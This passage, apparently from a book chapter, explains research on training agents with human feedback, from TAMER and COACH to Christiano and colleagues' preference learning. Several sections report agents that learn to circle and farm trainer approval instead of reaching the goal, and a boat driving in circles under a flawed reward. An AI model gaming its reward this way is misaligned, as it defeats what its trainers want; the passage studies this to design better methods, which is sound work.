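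Nineteen people each trained the car in three runs of twenty episodes. Knox and Stone counted the first run as practice and reported the other two. In the instructions they emailed to participants from the field of artificial intelligence, they asked people to drive the car themselves first, until they had a clear idea of the fastest route. They also warned that just getting the car to the goal was "not good enough", because trainers who settled too early were one of the biggest dangers to the results. These participants had practised the task before teaching it, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can train an agent to do something they can't do themselves.

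For comparison, Knox and Stone ran two agents that learned from the environment reward with Sarsa(λ), using the same kind of features. They tuned one, Sarsa-3, to collect as much reward as possible over its first three episodes, and the other, Sarsa-20, over its first twenty. To tune them, they varied one setting of the algorithm at a time and kept the best value, repeating this at least fifty times.

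On average, the TAMER agents did better than Sarsa-3 throughout and better than Sarsa-20 for the first five episodes, after which they and Sarsa-20 performed about equally well. Over the whole run, the TAMER agents collected more reward than either, and because each time step subtracts one point, they also needed less experience. Their advantage was much smaller than in Tetris, partly because Sarsa(λ) is known to work well in Mountain Car and its settings were chosen for this comparison.

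Results varied a good deal by trainer. Agents taught by the five best trainers consistently outperformed both Sarsa agents, while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than Sarsa-20. Knox and Stone picked these groups by their results over all three runs, including the practice run, so some of the gap may be luck. Even so, a person who buys a robot and trains it herself cannot count on getting the average result.

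In Mountain Car, the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better. Knox and Stone write that at least a fourth of the trainers in each task did not know how to program. Four out of nineteen is closer to a fifth, so either they rounded the figure or someone with a computer science background could not program.

The learning curves include neither the trainers' practice nor the repeated runs used to find good settings for the Sarsa agents. Those runs cost little in a simulation, but a company training a real car would have to pay for them.

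### What the trainers were asked to teach

The two experiments support the claim about sample complexity for early learning. There is less evidence about lay users, since each task had four of them. Knox and Stone said in 2008 that they separated the groups only to show that people without technical training could use the method, and that a proper comparison of the groups would probably require far more data and better controls.

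The published instructions show that the email to Tetris trainers from the field of artificial intelligence invited them to train the agent "to your preference", but also offered a choice of fine Russian vodka or a good dinner to whoever's agent earned the highest total score over ten games. The prize gave trainers a reason to teach safer play, even if they would have preferred an agent that stacks pieces dangerously high and then clears four lines at once.

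A direct test of whether people can teach the policies they prefer is to have them teach the same agent several behaviours. Knox, Stone and Breazeal later did this with a physical robot in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*. They describe it as the first demonstration that people can train multiple behaviours with such feedback without any change to the algorithm, so by their account the Tetris and Mountain Car experiments had not shown this.

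### Bringing the environment reward back

TAMER agents learned quickly but levelled off, while programs that learned from the environment reward started slowly and often went further. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get the benefits of both. They describe human feedback as rich but flawed. A single signal can indicate whether an action is good in the long run, but people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. They call environment reward poor because each signal carries little information, and flawless because it defines the best policy. It is flawless only if the programmer has chosen the right reward, which was not the case for the boat that drove in circles.

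The researchers reused two feedback models from the Mountain Car sessions, one from the best of the nineteen trainers and one from a trainer near the middle. They tried eight ways of giving such a model to a Sarsa(λ) agent, which then learned from the environment reward for 500 episodes. They repeated each experiment at least thirty times.

In the most successful method, the agent consults the feedback model only when it chooses an action. Sarsa(λ) produces an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

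Q(s, a) + weight × Ĥ(s, a)

After each episode, the agent multiplies the weight on the predicted feedback by 0.98, so the trainer's influence gradually disappears. Suppose the agent estimates a total reward of −100 for accelerating left and −98 for accelerating right, while the model predicts feedback of 0.8 for left and −0.5 for right. With a weight of 10, left scores −92 and right scores −103, so the agent follows the trainer. After 100 episodes, the weight has shrunk to about 1.3. If the estimates and predictions haven't changed, left now scores about −98.9 and right about −98.7, so the agent follows its own experience.

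Two other methods worked well. One added the predicted feedback to the environment reward, again with a shrinking weight. The other let the feedback model choose the action outright, always in the first episode and then less and less often. All three methods guided the agent's early behaviour and then faded out. Methods that altered the learner's internal model at the start mostly did badly. For example, an agent that received the predicted feedback as an extra feature learned less well than Sarsa(λ) alone.

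With the typical trainer's model, several combined agents collected more reward than either Sarsa(λ) or TAMER alone, both in total and over the last 100 episodes. With the best trainer's model, they also performed better than TAMER by the end, but only two methods collected more reward in total. Even with twice as many episodes, Sarsa(λ) still did worse than most of the successful combinations. In his dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward* (2012), Knox reports two techniques that consistently outperformed learning from either signal alone.

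One of the less successful methods used the feedback model only to judge how promising a state was, without comparing the actions in it, and had little effect. Knox and Stone suggest that trainers convey which action is better in a given state but not which states are better to be in. Consistent with this, Knox and colleagues had earlier found that an agent learned almost nothing when it modelled feedback as a judgement of states alone. However, the trainers may have left out information about states because they had adapted to TAMER, which does not use it.

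The starting estimates also mattered. On its own, Sarsa(λ) learned best when all its estimates began at 0, which is more than any action can earn in Mountain Car. Every action then looks worse once the agent has tried it, so the agent tries the others. This backfires when the agent also uses a trainer's model, because the estimates fall for the recommended actions it tries, while the bad actions it has not tried still look perfect. The combined agents did better with starting estimates of about −120, slightly worse than what a good policy earns, because the recommended actions could then prove better than expected. A lay trainer would be unlikely to find this setting.

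### What the combination gives up

The combined agent again needs a coded reward, which TAMER had made unnecessary. In Mountain Car, a programmer can write the reward in one line. A good reward for driving is hard to write, which was one of the original reasons for using human feedback, so the combined agent can be used there only after someone has written one.

It also needs more engineering. Knox and Stone tuned six settings of Sarsa(λ) and, for methods with an adjustable weight or similar constant, tried four to six values and reported the best. This selection favours the combined agents somewhat, although they had tuned the other settings for Sarsa(λ) on its own. They tested the methods only in Mountain Car, the only task where both TAMER and this type of reinforcement learning had worked at the time.

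The trainer also loses her final say. Her influence has to fade so that her mistakes don't permanently hold the agent back, but her preferences fade too. If she wants the car to climb gently and the reward depends only on time, the agent will start out climbing gently and then learn to hurry. The method therefore suits tasks where everyone already agrees on the goal and the trainer helps the agent reach it sooner. It doesn't suit a robot that should do what its owner likes, because the robot would eventually follow the reward instead of the owner's preferences.

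In the 2010 version, the trainer also had to finish before the agent began learning from the environment reward, so she couldn't intervene if it later learned a bad habit. *Peter Stone's Selected Publications* lists a 2012 algorithm that removes this restriction. It learns from both signals at once, accepts feedback at any time, and adjusts how much the trainer's model counts in different situations, but it still requires a coded reward.

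## Approval treated as reward: why agents learn to go in circles

The combined agents got their foresight from a coded reward. An agent could also get foresight from its trainer, by adding up the future approval it expects. The trainer might then have to press the approval key only when a robot reaches its dock, and the robot would work out the route. Knox and Stone tested this in a series of studies between 2012 and 2015. When a task ended at a goal, the agents that gave weight to future approval tended to avoid the goal.

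### A loop that pays better than the goal

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, looked up the discount factors in six earlier projects that had trained agents with human feedback. Researchers rarely go below 0.9 with a coded reward, but Cobot had used 0.7 and Sophie 0.75. A group training a prosthesis controller had used 0.99, but their agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13 percent of its value. Nobody had remarked that all six groups had made their agents unusually short-sighted.

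Knox and Stone's explanation starts with trainers' tendency to praise more than they punish. Most of Sophie's trainers did this from the start, and so did TAMER's. Among 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more praise than punishment and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear even ten lines in a game, and their trainers still gave them more praise than punishment.

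In many tasks, an agent can return to a state it has already visited and repeat the loop. Knox and Stone call the loop a positive circuit if the agent receives more praise than punishment along the way. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent receives no more approval.

In an invented example, a robot can take a five-step path to its dock, where the episode ends, and its trainer gives +1 for each step. It can also circle the kitchen table in four steps, and she gives +1, +1, +1 and −1 on each lap. With discount factor γ, the path is worth 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴, and circling forever is worth (1 + γ + γ² − γ³) / (1 − γ⁴).

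| Discount factor γ | Path to the dock | Circling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.36 | 3.27 |
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 5.76 |
| 0.99 | 4.90 | 50.75 |
| 1 | 5 | no limit |

The robot should dock when the discount factor γ is 0.8 and circle when it is 0.9. The trainer could try to correct the circling with extra praise at the dock, but at γ = 0.9 would have to give about 3.5 points for the last step instead of 1, and at γ = 0.99 about 49. At γ = 1, no finite amount is enough.

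### Agents that got worse with practice

To see whether real feedback contains such loops, Knox and Stone used each of the 19 feedback models from the last run of the earlier Mountain Car experiment as the reward for a new agent. The agents practised for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps, with no person present. All 19 agents ran out of time in every one of the last 500 episodes when the discount factor was 1, as did 18 when it was 0.99.

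For every model, the agent learned to collect more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Yet at γ = 1 the cars drove well at first and then got worse, and all five that Knox and Stone watched were repeating a circuit. But the trainers had taught TAMER agents, which respond only to immediate approval. They might have given different feedback if they had seen the car going round in circles.

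Knox and Stone therefore used live trainers in the next experiment, recruiting them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The trainers were asked to teach a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. They watched video instructions, steered the robot themselves and had a practice session. The real session lasted about four minutes, ending when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

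The agent, called VI-TAMER, learned a feedback model Ĥ as TAMER does, but it also had a map of the maze. It used the map to calculate a value V for each cell by repeatedly applying the rule

V(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)

where s′ is the cell that the action leads to. It updated every cell about 40 times per move, so the robot's behaviour kept up with the latest feedback. If it failed, the likely cause was what the agent was trying to maximise, since it was maximising it almost perfectly.

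Knox and Stone analysed 42 trainers, each randomly assigned to one of five discount factors (γ). They show the success rates only in a chart, but their group sizes and significance tests imply that the robot reached the water all five times for all ten trainers at γ = 0, seven of eight at 0.7, five of ten at 0.9 and one of seven at 1. With groups this small, the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 0 and 1 is very unlikely to be.

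Within each group, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any that did. Trainers adapted to some extent, all giving more praise than punishment at γ = 0 and most giving more punishment at 0.99 and 1. One trainer in the 0.9 group said the robot hardly responded to the reward key and only the punishment key worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who had mostly punished.

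A trainer can avoid the problem by only punishing, because the robot will then hurry to the goal to end the punishment. This works only if every way the task can end is good. If the maze also has a pit closer than the water, the robot will head for the pit.

### Praise as a message

A positive circuit is a mistake only if the learner is trying to collect as much reward as possible. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) notes that psychologists have often assumed learners treat rewards from people this way. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) examined what teachers assume. An owner who gives her dog a biscuit may expect it to work for more biscuits, or to understand that it has just done the right thing. These expectations lead to the same training if the dog cares only about the next biscuit, but to different training if it also values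 later ones and can walk in a loop to get them.

In their first experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. Each of 24 dogs made a single move, and the participant responded on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to 1 (a few treats), with scolding and praise in between. Together the moves covered the whole yard, so the researchers could calculate the total reward for any route. One six-step loop led along the path and back through the garden to the start. Its total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants, with an average of 1.20. Yet 92 percent said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises, a similar trade, to nothing at all.

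These participants never saw a dog complete the loop. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog was scripted to improve gradually, walk perfectly to the house on days six and seven, and take the loop on day eight. Twenty-four people still gave it more reward than punishment for the loop, though this was a smaller majority. Participants also gave smaller rewards for correct steps as the dog improved. Ho and colleagues suggest that some were weaning the dog off rewards, which the communication account doesn't fully explain.

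*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which people taught algorithms that responded to their feedback. Some of these algorithms maximised reward, and others treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted. Across three sets of experiments, people were strongly biased towards using feedback to communicate. The experiments in *Punishment* are consistent with this, since people expected a punishment that conveyed a message but imposed no loss on the recipient to work as well as one that did impose a loss.

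A learner that treats feedback as evidence has no reason to go in circles. Suppose it starts with even odds that its teacher wants the left or the right route, and assumes that she praises 90% of correct moves and 10% of wrong ones. If she praises a move to the left, the odds in favour of the left route become 9 to 1, and if she praises a second, they become 81 to 1. Further praise makes the learner more certain, but the learner gains nothing by retracing its steps to get more.

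The communication account supports treating each signal as a judgement of a recent action, as TAMER does. But people do not all reward the same things. In the first dog experiment, 17 participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, while another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. An agent that considers only immediate approval won't go in circles to accumulate praise, but if both directions along the path earn the same praise, it won't learn which way to go.

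### Judging one action at a time

Setting the discount factor to 0 was the most reliable remedy in the maze when the task ended at the water, but it means the trainer has to do all the looking ahead. In the invented example, the path and the loop both begin with +1, so a robot that considers only the next signal has no reason to choose the path. The trainer has to see where the turn towards the table leads and disapprove of it at once. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) describes this as micromanaging. The agent learns which step to take in each situation but not what the steps are for, so if something blocks the usual route, the trainer has to teach it a new one.

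### Removing the ending

Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, tried to keep the agent's foresight while removing its reason to avoid the goal. They made the task continuing, which means that it never ends from the agent's point of view. When the robot reached the water, it moved back to the start, and the agent treated this as another move, so approval on the next trip counted as a consequence of finishing the last one. If the robot in the invented example also returned to its starting point after docking, it would receive +1 at every step of the path, forever. At γ = 0.9, this gives a discounted total of 10, compared with 5.76 for the loop.

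Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with 107 trainers. The robot reached the water five times within 300 steps for 14 of 20 trainers when the discount factor γ was 0.9, 19 of 23 when it was 0.99 and 12 of 23 when it was 1. The discount factor made little difference except at γ = 1, which researchers generally avoid in tasks without an end. Knox and Stone call the result at 0.99 the first known case of people successfully training a far-sighted agent with live feedback.

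These trainers took part at a different time from the earlier 42, so the two experiments can't be compared cleanly. A later study allowed a better comparison by randomly assigning people to one of two versions of the maze, both with an added pit. One version ended when the agent reached the water or the pit, and the other continued. The discount factor was 0.99 throughout. With VI-TAMER, the 15 trainers in the continuing version succeeded significantly more often than the 16 in the version that ended.

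The far-sighted agents had also learned something about the goal. Knox and Stone took the successfully trained robots from the continuing maze and started them from each of ten cells off the best route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 found the water from all ten. They then blocked the best route near the water. Nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1 and none at lower values. Robots with different discount factors may have visited different cells during training, which could explain some of the difference in the first test.

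Turning the task into a continuing one changes the problem, however. An engineer has to decide what happens after the goal, and the agent then finishes partly for what comes next. A robot that docks for the night has no next trip on which to earn approval unless someone writes one into its model of the world. The remedy also works only if the agent earns more approval per step on the right path than in the loop. If a trainer praised every step on the path, in either direction, the agent would earn the same amount per step either way.

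### Mazes too large to plan

VI-TAMER could recalculate the value of every cell because there were only 30. In larger tasks, agents usually focus their calculations on states they can reach soon. Knox and Stone tested a version that did this in the continuing maze, again at γ = 0.99. The median time to first reach the water was about 70 steps for the 22 robots that used the full method and 250 for the 19 that planned locally.

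They suspect that praise was again responsible. All values start at zero, and generous feedback soon raises the values of the cells the robot has visited. Cells near the water stay at zero, so the robot keeps returning to familiar cells, and the trainer gets no chance to praise it near the goal. Higher starting values would make the robot explore, but it would then seem to ignore its trainer for a long time.

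In the maze with a pit, when the task ended at the water or the pit, the local planner succeeded more often than the full planner. Knox and Stone suggest this was because the local planner was worse at finding circuits that earned positive reward. Better planning made the robot less useful to its trainers because the total reward it was maximising did not match what they wanted.

Mountain Car showed a similar limit. Knox and Stone changed the task so that it never ended, and reused the 19 old feedback models. At every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, the cars did better than in the version that ended. But their performance still fell as the discount factor rose above 0.7, and was especially poor above 0.9. In 2015 Knox and Stone therefore recommended that practical applications use only immediate approval, and that researchers keep working on far-sighted learning in tasks without an end.

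## COACH: feedback that depends on what the agent already does

TAMER works best if a trainer's opinion of an action stays the same. Knox and colleagues suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but Cobot's users may have given less feedback because they were bored. To look for an effect that boredom could not explain, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people would praise an action by one learner and punish the same action by another (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017).

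### The same step after three different histories

Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The paper does not state how many people took part. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Participants saw examples of all three and learned which kind of dog they had. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, whose labels included a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats.

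Each dog walked to the goal three times, following a script that ignored the feedback. On the third walk, every dog's behavior was "alright". The groups differed only in the earlier walks they had seen, and the researchers compared the groups' feedback on the first step of the third walk.

| Group | First two walks | Third walk | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | bad | alright | 9.8 | 24 |
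| Steady | alright | alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Degrading | good | alright | −10.8 | −18 |

The improving group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Tiredness would not lead one group to praise a step that the others punished, though it might make trainers respond less. The participants' judgements therefore depended on the dog's history, although we can't tell how much of this effect came from watching the dog and how much from being told in advance that it was bad, alright or good.

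### Praise that goes out of date

This is a problem for a learner that stores each judgement as a fixed label. MacGlashan and colleagues explain why with three actions of increasing quality. These could be a dog's three routes home, with going through the flower bed worth 0 to its owner, going around it worth 6, and taking the path worth 10. The owner judges each walk by comparing it with what the dog usually does.

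At first the dog always tramples the flowers. One day it goes around them, and its owner gives it 6 points. Going around becomes its habit, and she stops responding. Later it tries the path, which is 4 points better than going around, so she gives it 4. A learner that stores these numbers has a 6 for the detour and a 4 for the path, so it goes back to the detour, even though the path is better and the owner judged every walk consistently.

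TAMER can make this mistake because it skips the update when the trainer is silent, which leaves the old 6 in place. The owner can correct the mistake by punishing the detour. The steady group in the experiment punished a mediocre step that the dog kept repeating, so real trainers might often make this correction. But they would have to spend time offsetting praise that was appropriate when they gave it.

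### The advantage of an action

Reinforcement learning has a name for the owner's comparison. The advantage of an action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward expected if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total expected if it follows its current policy from s onward, so it equals the average of the Q values weighted by how often the agent chooses each action. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is therefore how much better an action is than the agent's average choice in that state. With no coded reward, these values are the ones the trainer has in mind.

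For the dog, the advantages change with its habit:

| The dog's habit | V | Through the flowers | Around them | Along the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the flowers | 0 | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Around them | 6 | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| Along the path | 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 |

Feedback that follows this table has three features that MacGlashan and colleagues trace to the study of animal and human training. Bigger improvements get bigger responses. Praise for an action shrinks as the learner takes it more often, so a dog that goes around the flowers half the time and through them otherwise gets only 3 points for going around. Trainers also start to punish an action they once praised as an improvement when the learner can do better. Once the dog always takes the path, the owner has no improvement left to praise, which would explain why satisfied users stop giving feedback.

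The experiment fits this model only partly. A steady dog's detour has an advantage of zero because the dog always takes it, but participants still punished the detour. They may have judged the dog against the assigned task as well as its past behaviour, or expected it to respond to two rounds of criticism. The evidence that feedback depends on the learner's behaviour is stronger than the evidence that it equals the advantage.

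Later work has often adopted the stronger claim. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the method and treats human feedback as an unbiased estimate of the advantage. A review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cites the 2017 result and calls the advantage the more appropriate way to represent such feedback. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) found, in data from 50 people, that nearly identical behaviour received very different feedback at different times. This could reflect changing standards or inconsistency.

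### How COACH uses the feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), around the advantage. In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy, with adjustable parameters θ, and the critic estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse each step went than expected. If a trainer already provides this estimate, she can replace the critic.

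The update follows from a standard result about policies. Let π(s, a) be the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) the direction in which to change θ to raise that probability fastest. To increase the total reward it expects, the agent should change θ, in each state it visits, in the direction

Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

where the sum runs over all the actions. But the agent takes only one action at a time, and takes some more often than others. To stop frequent actions from counting too much, it divides each update by the probability of the action it took:

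change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here f is the trainer's feedback and α is the step size. Each action triggers its update with probability π(s, a), so π(s, a) cancels in the average update, which is the sum above with f in place of Q.

The trainer can give the advantage instead of Q because subtracting V(s) doesn't change the average policy update. The probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total, and the gradients ∇π(s, a) add up to zero. V(s) is the same for every action in that state, so its total contribution is V(s) times zero.

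Positive feedback makes the chosen action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely, with larger feedback causing a larger change. If the dog goes around the flowers 10 percent of the time and through them otherwise, V is 0.6 and going around has an advantage of 5.4. With a step size of 0.1 and a softmax, a common formula for turning preferences into probabilities, a single feedback of 5.4 raises the probability of going around from 10 to about 23 percent. When the dog later tries the path and gets 4 points, the path becomes more likely, because COACH doesn't compare the 4 with the 6 the dog once got for going around.

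When the trainer gives no feedback, COACH does not change the agent's behavior. A real-time version for robots links each feedback signal to what the robot did a fixed time earlier. It also keeps a fading record of the actions before that, called an eligibility trace, so that praise can reinforce those actions too.

### What convergence means here

COACH converges to a local optimum if the trainer's feedback equals, on average, either Q or the advantage under the agent's current policy. A local optimum is a policy that no small adjustment would improve, although a very different policy might be better. The convergence result doesn't establish how long training takes.

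No trainer can meet this assumption exactly. She would have to "peer inside" the learner to know its policy, as MacGlashan and colleagues put it, so in practice she estimates the policy by watching what the learner does. She would also have to give feedback of the right magnitude, and the dog experiment did not test whether people do this.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues argued that an agent should also respond well to the various ways people are likely to give feedback, before trainer and agent have much experience together. Their paper, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), analyses COACH under several kinds of feedback and proves that an episodic variant, E-COACH, converges when the feedback is the advantage. The proof uses the fact that advantages average to zero under the current policy, so if an eligibility trace credits later feedback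 to an earlier action, the extra credit cancels out on average.

### Three kinds of simulated trainer

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER to see what happens when feedback doesn't match an algorithm's assumptions. Each learner had to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding a row of forbidden cells. A program supplied the feedback, and the researchers ran each combination of algorithm and type of feedback 99 times.

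Q-learning did well with an ordinary reward of 5 at the goal and −1 in the forbidden cells. TAMER could fail to learn from this reward, and COACH did poorly until the researchers gave it an eligibility trace. When the program instead gave fixed approval for each correct action, Q-learning went in circles rather than ending the task. TAMER did slightly better than COACH with this feedback.

COACH did best when the feedback was the advantage under the learner's current policy. TAMER never improved within 100 episodes in 29 percent of its runs, and Q-learning was still doing badly after 100 episodes in 14 percent. But the program giving the feedback could calculate the advantage exactly, which favours COACH more than a human trainer would. The comparison shows how badly an algorithm can do with feedback it wasn't designed for, but not which kind of feedback people give.

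### Nexi and the TurtleBot

The first TAMER agent with a body was Nexi, a wheeled social robot at MIT. In 2013, Knox and colleagues taught it five behaviours by changing only the feedback and how the trainer moved an object around it. Knox was the only trainer, and he used a remote control with one button for approval and one for disapproval. Engineers had given Nexi four actions (turn left, turn right, move forward and stay still) and two features, the object's distance and angle, which infrared cameras tracked.

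Teaching Nexi to go up to the object took 27.3 minutes of active training. Stopping at a conversational distance took 9.5 minutes, moving away from an object behind it 7.3, turning to face away from the object 5.9, and throwing a "tantrum" when someone took the object away 4.7. Going up to the object took the longest partly because the trainer was still learning. He taught the other four behaviors after another half day of practice, using a strategy the researchers describe as anecdotally better.

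Nearly all the failed sessions had the same kind of cause. When the object moved out of the cameras' range, Nexi kept acting on its last known position, and the trainer, unaware of this, gave feedback as if Nexi could still see the object. The researchers added an alarm to warn the trainer. They also made each action last 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, because Nexi took a moment to start moving and feedback could otherwise be applied to the wrong action. Lay trainers would probably need these aids even more than the robot's developer did.

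MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, again with five behaviours and a co-author as the trainer. Engineers had defined five actions and designed image features that picked out the colours of a pink ball and of a cylinder with an orange top. The trainer used a game controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including the time spent checking that it worked.

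The TurtleBot needed less human time than Nexi, but not necessarily less experience. It chose an action every 33 milliseconds, or about 3,600 in two minutes. Nexi acted more slowly and made at most about 1,100 decisions in its longest training. The robots and tasks also differed too much to judge which algorithm is better from either training time or the number of decisions.

The researchers also trained TAMER on the TurtleBot to compare it directly with COACH. Both algorithms learned to follow the ball, to hide from it, and to approach it when it was far and back away when it was near. Only COACH learned the two behaviours that the trainer built up in stages. When the task was to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, TAMER forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and the robot drifted off course.

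The researchers constructed a case to show how praise can cause forgetting. They used TAMER to teach the TurtleBot to stay still when it saw the ball, with many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it moved forward. If the agent had predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for moving, for example, a single reward of 1 could pull its prediction for staying below 3. In COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

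For the other staged behaviour, the trainer used the ball as a lure. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, led it to the cylinder with the ball, and then gave +4 to reinforce the whole approach. COACH applied this signal to a long stretch of earlier actions, which TAMER cannot do. TAMER's failure here is better evidence about how far back credit reaches than about changing standards.

The comparison also favours COACH because the trainer gave larger rewards for larger improvements and tapered them off, which is the style of feedback COACH is designed for. The researchers call the results qualitative and report no score, so the evidence of success is that the robot visibly did what its trainer wanted. Like the Nexi study, this one shows that an expert can teach a physical robot several behaviours with a few buttons, but it doesn't show that a lay trainer could.

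### Robot studies with outside participants

Recent studies have included other people, but often to correct the robot rather than to approve or disapprove of what it does. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), 14 people with very little experience of robot arms (an average of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 5) spent two hours correcting a real arm by sharing control of it. The study mainly examined what giving corrections was like. Participants worked with both an initial policy and an improved one, but the researchers had improved it using data from experts, not from the participants.

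In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 participants from a university pool corrected a robot arm in words during a one-hour session. The robot updated its learned reward after each correction, so they always judged its latest behaviour. They watched a simulation because some of the methods being compared made the arm move erratically. The new method, FLEX, kept performing well after learning a participant's wishes, while the others got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. The researchers later used the corrections and expert demonstrations to train a physical arm.

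Corrections carry more information than approval. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) used feedback such as "more to the left" to guide agents that also had a coded reward. In simulated billiards, this method needed a fifth as many labels as good-or-bad feedback for the same gain in learning speed. In simulated robot navigation, it needed almost a tenth as many for the same performance. But programs supplied the labels in these comparisons, and the researchers used human feedback only in the final test with a real robot.

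### What trainers believe the agent can do

A trainer's judgement may depend on what she expects the agent to do in future as well as on what it does now. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied this with comparison feedback in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. In their model, a person tends to choose the behaviour whose actions have the higher total advantage under the policy she believes the agent will follow after training.

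They give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose that arriving by the short road is worth 1, driving off the cliff is worth −1, and taking the long road is worth 0. If the car falls off 10 percent of the time, the short road is worth 0.8 on average. If it falls off 60 percent of the time, the short road is worth −0.2. A person who overestimates how well the car drives may therefore teach it to take the short road when it can't do so safely.

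The researchers simulated such mistakes in a grid with cliffs. An agent that always moved as intended earned an average return of 7.92 when the simulated labeller knew this, and 3.47 when the labeller assumed that half the agent's moves would be random. An agent that did move at random half the time averaged −7.36 when the labeller knew this, and −8.45 when the labeller assumed perfect control. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels, but when 10 percent of moves were random, assuming perfect control worked better.

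In an experiment, one group of people first watched a video of a simulated car driving safely, a second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each with a faster clip and a more cautious one. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks. The researchers analysed 46 per group, using only answers given with extreme confidence.

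People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes would be the more cautious one about 31 percentage points more often than the other person. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The experiment shows that beliefs can change judgements, but the researchers did not train a car on these preferences, so it does not show how much the car's behaviour would change.

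A trainer who watches an agent learn can keep updating her beliefs about it, but someone who compares recorded clips may know little about its current abilities. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing the evaluator a representative sample of the agent's latest behaviour before she judges. They warn that leaving the agent's failures out of the sample could steer her towards the preferences the developers want.

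## Choosing between video clips: the backflip and Atari experiments

With TAMER and COACH, the trainer has to be present while the agent learns. That is practical for a few games of Tetris, but not for an agent that needs a thousand hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by using comparison feedback. They showed people pairs of short video clips of the agent and asked which was better. A program learned to predict these choices, and the agent practised using its predictions as the reward, without a person having to watch. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted non-experts to be able to teach tasks they couldn't necessarily demonstrate, as long as they could recognise when the tasks were done well.

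### Turning choices into a reward

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment and uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to collect as much predicted reward as it can.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. She chooses the better one, calls a tie, or answers that she can't tell, in which case the software discards the pair.
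3. The reward model, a neural network that predicts a reward for every step, adjusts to fit the choices people have made.

Unlike a TAMER agent, this agent adds up predicted rewards over time, with a discount factor of 0.99 in Atari games and 0.995 for simulated robots. The person only has to judge what happens in the clip, and the agent works out how to produce the behavior the person prefers.

To connect rewards with choices, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores:

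probability of choosing clip 1 = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over the steps of each clip. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

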